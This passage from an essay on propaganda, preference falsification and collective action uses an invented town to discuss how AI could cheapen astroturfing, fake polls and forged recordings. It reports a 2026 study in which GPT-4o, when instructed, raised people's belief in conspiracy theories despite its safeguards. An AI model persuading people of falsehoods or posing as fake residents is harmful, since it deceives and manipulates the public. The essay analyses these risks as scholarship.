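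Public knowledge of this kind matters because people often need others to join them before they can act on a belief. Suppose all 10,000 residents of the invented town have privately stopped believing that the next town is empty. One of them would like to help clear the roadblock, but she can't move it alone and might get into trouble for trying, so she needs to know what her neighbours think. She sees them wearing masks and staying off the road, and concludes that they believe the story. But they, like her, wear masks because everyone else seems to believe it. Her own mask adds to that impression, and nobody tries to clear the roadblock.

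The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means hiding what one really wants because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he uses it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Each person in his model has a threshold, the share of the population that must be openly opposed before he will join in. Kuran gives ten people these thresholds, in per cent:

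0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

In a group of ten, one person protests whatever the others do. Everyone else will join only if at least 20% of the group is already protesting, so the protest stops at 10%. If the second person's threshold drops from 20% to 10%, he joins the first. That makes 20%, which brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A change in one person, too small to show up in an opinion poll, turns a lone protest into a revolution. Kuran cites a survey in which 76% of East Germans said, a year after their revolution, that it had taken them completely by surprise.

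Thresholds are hard to measure, and the model can explain almost any outcome after the event. But an experiment in Saudi Arabia supports its central premise, that people misjudge what others privately think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the great majority of the young married men surveyed in Riyadh thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, without telling them anything new about women's work itself, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

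In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. If a leaflet goes through every door, all 10,000 residents can learn that the next town is inhabited, but each will still wonder whether the neighbours read theirs or believed it. If somebody reads the leaflet aloud in the square, the listeners can see each other listening. On 21 December 1989, a crowd in Bucharest began to boo the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech on live television. The broadcast broke off for a few minutes, but viewers had already heard the shouting. He fled the next day. Before the broadcast, most Romanians probably knew that he was unpopular, but the shouting showed viewers that others knew it too.

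Censors seem to understand this. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that Chinese censors left up many posts that harshly criticised the government. They mainly removed posts about events that might bring people together in the street, whether or not the writer supported the government.

### Propaganda that people know to be propaganda

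A government may also survive by exaggerating its strength, even when people expect it to. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), the economist Chris Edmond models a regime that falls if enough citizens rise against it, though none of them knows exactly how many that would take. Each citizen receives a slightly inaccurate signal of the regime's strength, and the regime can secretly spend resources to make all the signals look stronger. Citizens know it may do this, but they can't simply subtract the exaggeration, because its size depends on the regime's actual strength, which they don't know.

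Edmond finds that if the number of signals citizens get stays the same and each becomes precise enough, the regime gets harder to overthrow. More precise signals would help citizens if nobody tampered with them, but they also make the regime's manipulation more effective. If citizens instead get more signals, and the regime needs more resources to manipulate them all, it usually gets easier to overthrow. The exception is when manipulation has strong economies of scale, meaning that each further signal takes far fewer resources to corrupt than the one before.

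One model of propaganda suggests that many new channels of information may not help people much if one deceiver can cheaply corrupt them all. The model deals with beliefs about a regime's strength, not with false stories, and it assumes that citizens can't talk to each other. AI could make corrupting many channels cheap. A propaganda office that wants to infiltrate ten times as many discussion groups needs nearly ten times as many people, but one that uses AI mainly needs more computing power.

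The organisation in the invented town can also lie more easily about the neighbours' opinions than about the next town. A resident who buys a loaf in the next town knows that the evacuation story is false. But to discover that most of her neighbours are only pretending to believe it, she would have to talk frankly with many of them, and each conversation could get her into trouble. The organisation could fill the town's online forum with AI residents who thank the authorities and scold doubters, and publish a false poll in which 94% support the roadblock. Real residents who had stopped believing the story would read this and keep quiet.

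### What AI adds after exposure

When a deceiver can no longer hide the evidence, he can still attack the person who presents it. Russian trolls called Lyudmila Savchuk a CIA operative, and Giskes told London that two escaped agents had joined the Germans. With AI, the organisation could also forge a recording in which the walker admits that she never left the town, and send it to her neighbours before she gets home. The forgery would work best on people who don't know her, because she can deny it to her friends in person.

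Another method is to bury the true account under false ones. If residents hear one true explanation of the lights in the next town and one false one that seems equally good, they may give each a 50% chance. If they hear nine equally plausible false ones, they may give the true one only 10%. The nine don't have to agree with each other, so the deceiver avoids most of the work of keeping an account consistent. But this only works on residents who can't or won't go and look.

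China's government has long used a related method without AI. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated, partly from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office, that it fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The people writing the posts rarely argued with critics. They mostly praised the country or changed the subject, in bursts that often came when a protest seemed likely. Such posts need no skill in debate, so even a fairly weak AI model could write them.

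The deceiver can also dismiss true evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who know a convincing video can be false have a reason to doubt a real one.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses. When the scandal appeared in writing, a politician who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than one who apologised or stayed silent. The false claim worked on both supporters and opponents. When people saw the scandal on video, the same claim had little or no effect.

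That is encouraging for video, but the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before ordinary people could make realistic video with AI. Other experiments suggest that video could lose this protection. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real political videos were fake, but no better at spotting fake ones. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama, which left more of them uncertain than deceived. The uncertain participants then trusted news on social media less.

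False denials also worked before deepfakes existed. In 1995, Crypto AG denied reports that its machines were rigged, and many of its customers kept buying them. A customer may accept a poor denial when accepting the truth would be expensive, so a better excuse adds little.

### Conversations that correct beliefs

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against it over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers were no longer inclined to believe their theory after the conversation. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and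 rated 127 true and one misleading.

The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence could not shift them. The AI may have succeeded partly because it could answer each person's particular arguments. A leaflet about the collapse of the World Trade Center can't answer a reader's question about one specific beam. In follow-up experiments in 2025, Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade people without using facts, and most of the effect disappeared. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. So the effect seems to depend on the evidence rather than on any special trust in machines.

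AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against theories that people were unsure about. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it, even with its ordinary safeguards. A later corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the AI much worse at promoting them. Requiring accuracy therefore gives the truth an advantage, but a deceiver running the AI will not require it. In the 2026 debate experiments, too, making false claims did little to hurt the AI's performance.

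In the invented town, the organisation decides which chatbots residents can reach and what news those chatbots receive. A resident with an open-weight model on her laptop could ask it what an evacuated town should look like from a hill at night, but the model would have no information about last week. In Costello's study, by contrast, the AI could draw on decades of published evidence about old controversies. The people it talked to had also agreed to take part, and someone who distrusts the government and the technology companies may never start such a conversation.

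Even a perfect correction, if made in private, would not show silent doubters that others doubt too. If all 10,000 residents learned from an honest chatbot on the same evening that the next town was inhabited, each would still suppose that the neighbours thought it was empty. The Saudi experiment suggests also telling people how many others have changed their minds, though the residents would have to trust whoever did the counting.

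### People who believe nothing

In "Truth and Politics" (1967), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that the surest long-term result of constant lying is cynicism rather than belief in the lies. She described this cynicism as "an absolute refusal to believe in the truth of anything", however well established. She thought consistent lying destroys people's ability to find their bearings by telling truth from falsehood. In a 1974 interview, she added that a people that can't believe anything can't make up its mind or act, and that a ruler can then do what he likes with it.

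The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, people's general trust in the media did not fall when politicians called true stories misinformation. But one false claim in a survey is very different from the years of lying Arendt had in mind.

Cynicism would suit a deceiver who only wants people to do nothing, because that may require hardly any belief. Suppose a resident thinks contamination would be 100 times as bad for her as missing a trip to the next town. She will stay at home as long as she gives the story more than a 1% chance of being true. A cynic who trusts neither the organisation nor the walker, and puts the chance at 50%, stays at home just as a firm believer does. The organisation no longer needs to persuade her, only to keep her unsure.

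Somebody with a strong reason to go needs less doubt before taking the risk. If a woman's mother lives in the next town, contamination may seem only twice as bad to her as not knowing whether her mother is safe. She would stay at home if she were sure of the contamination, but she will go once she puts the chance of it below 50%.

Cynicism is useless to a deceiver who needs people to do something difficult. A bulletin will not get residents who believe nothing to board buses, hand over a neighbour or fight. They may also ignore a true flood warning. The Allies needed the German commanders near Calais to believe in Patton's fictitious army firmly enough to hold back divisions that were badly needed in Normandy.

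A cynical population can stay quiet for years, since people who distrust everyone also distrust anybody who asks them to join a protest. But their obedience then rests on fear and on what each expects the others to do, rather than on belief. Kuran's ten people were in that position when only one of them was protesting. In a town where nobody believes the story, a few residents who stop pretending in public could be enough to get the rest to join them.
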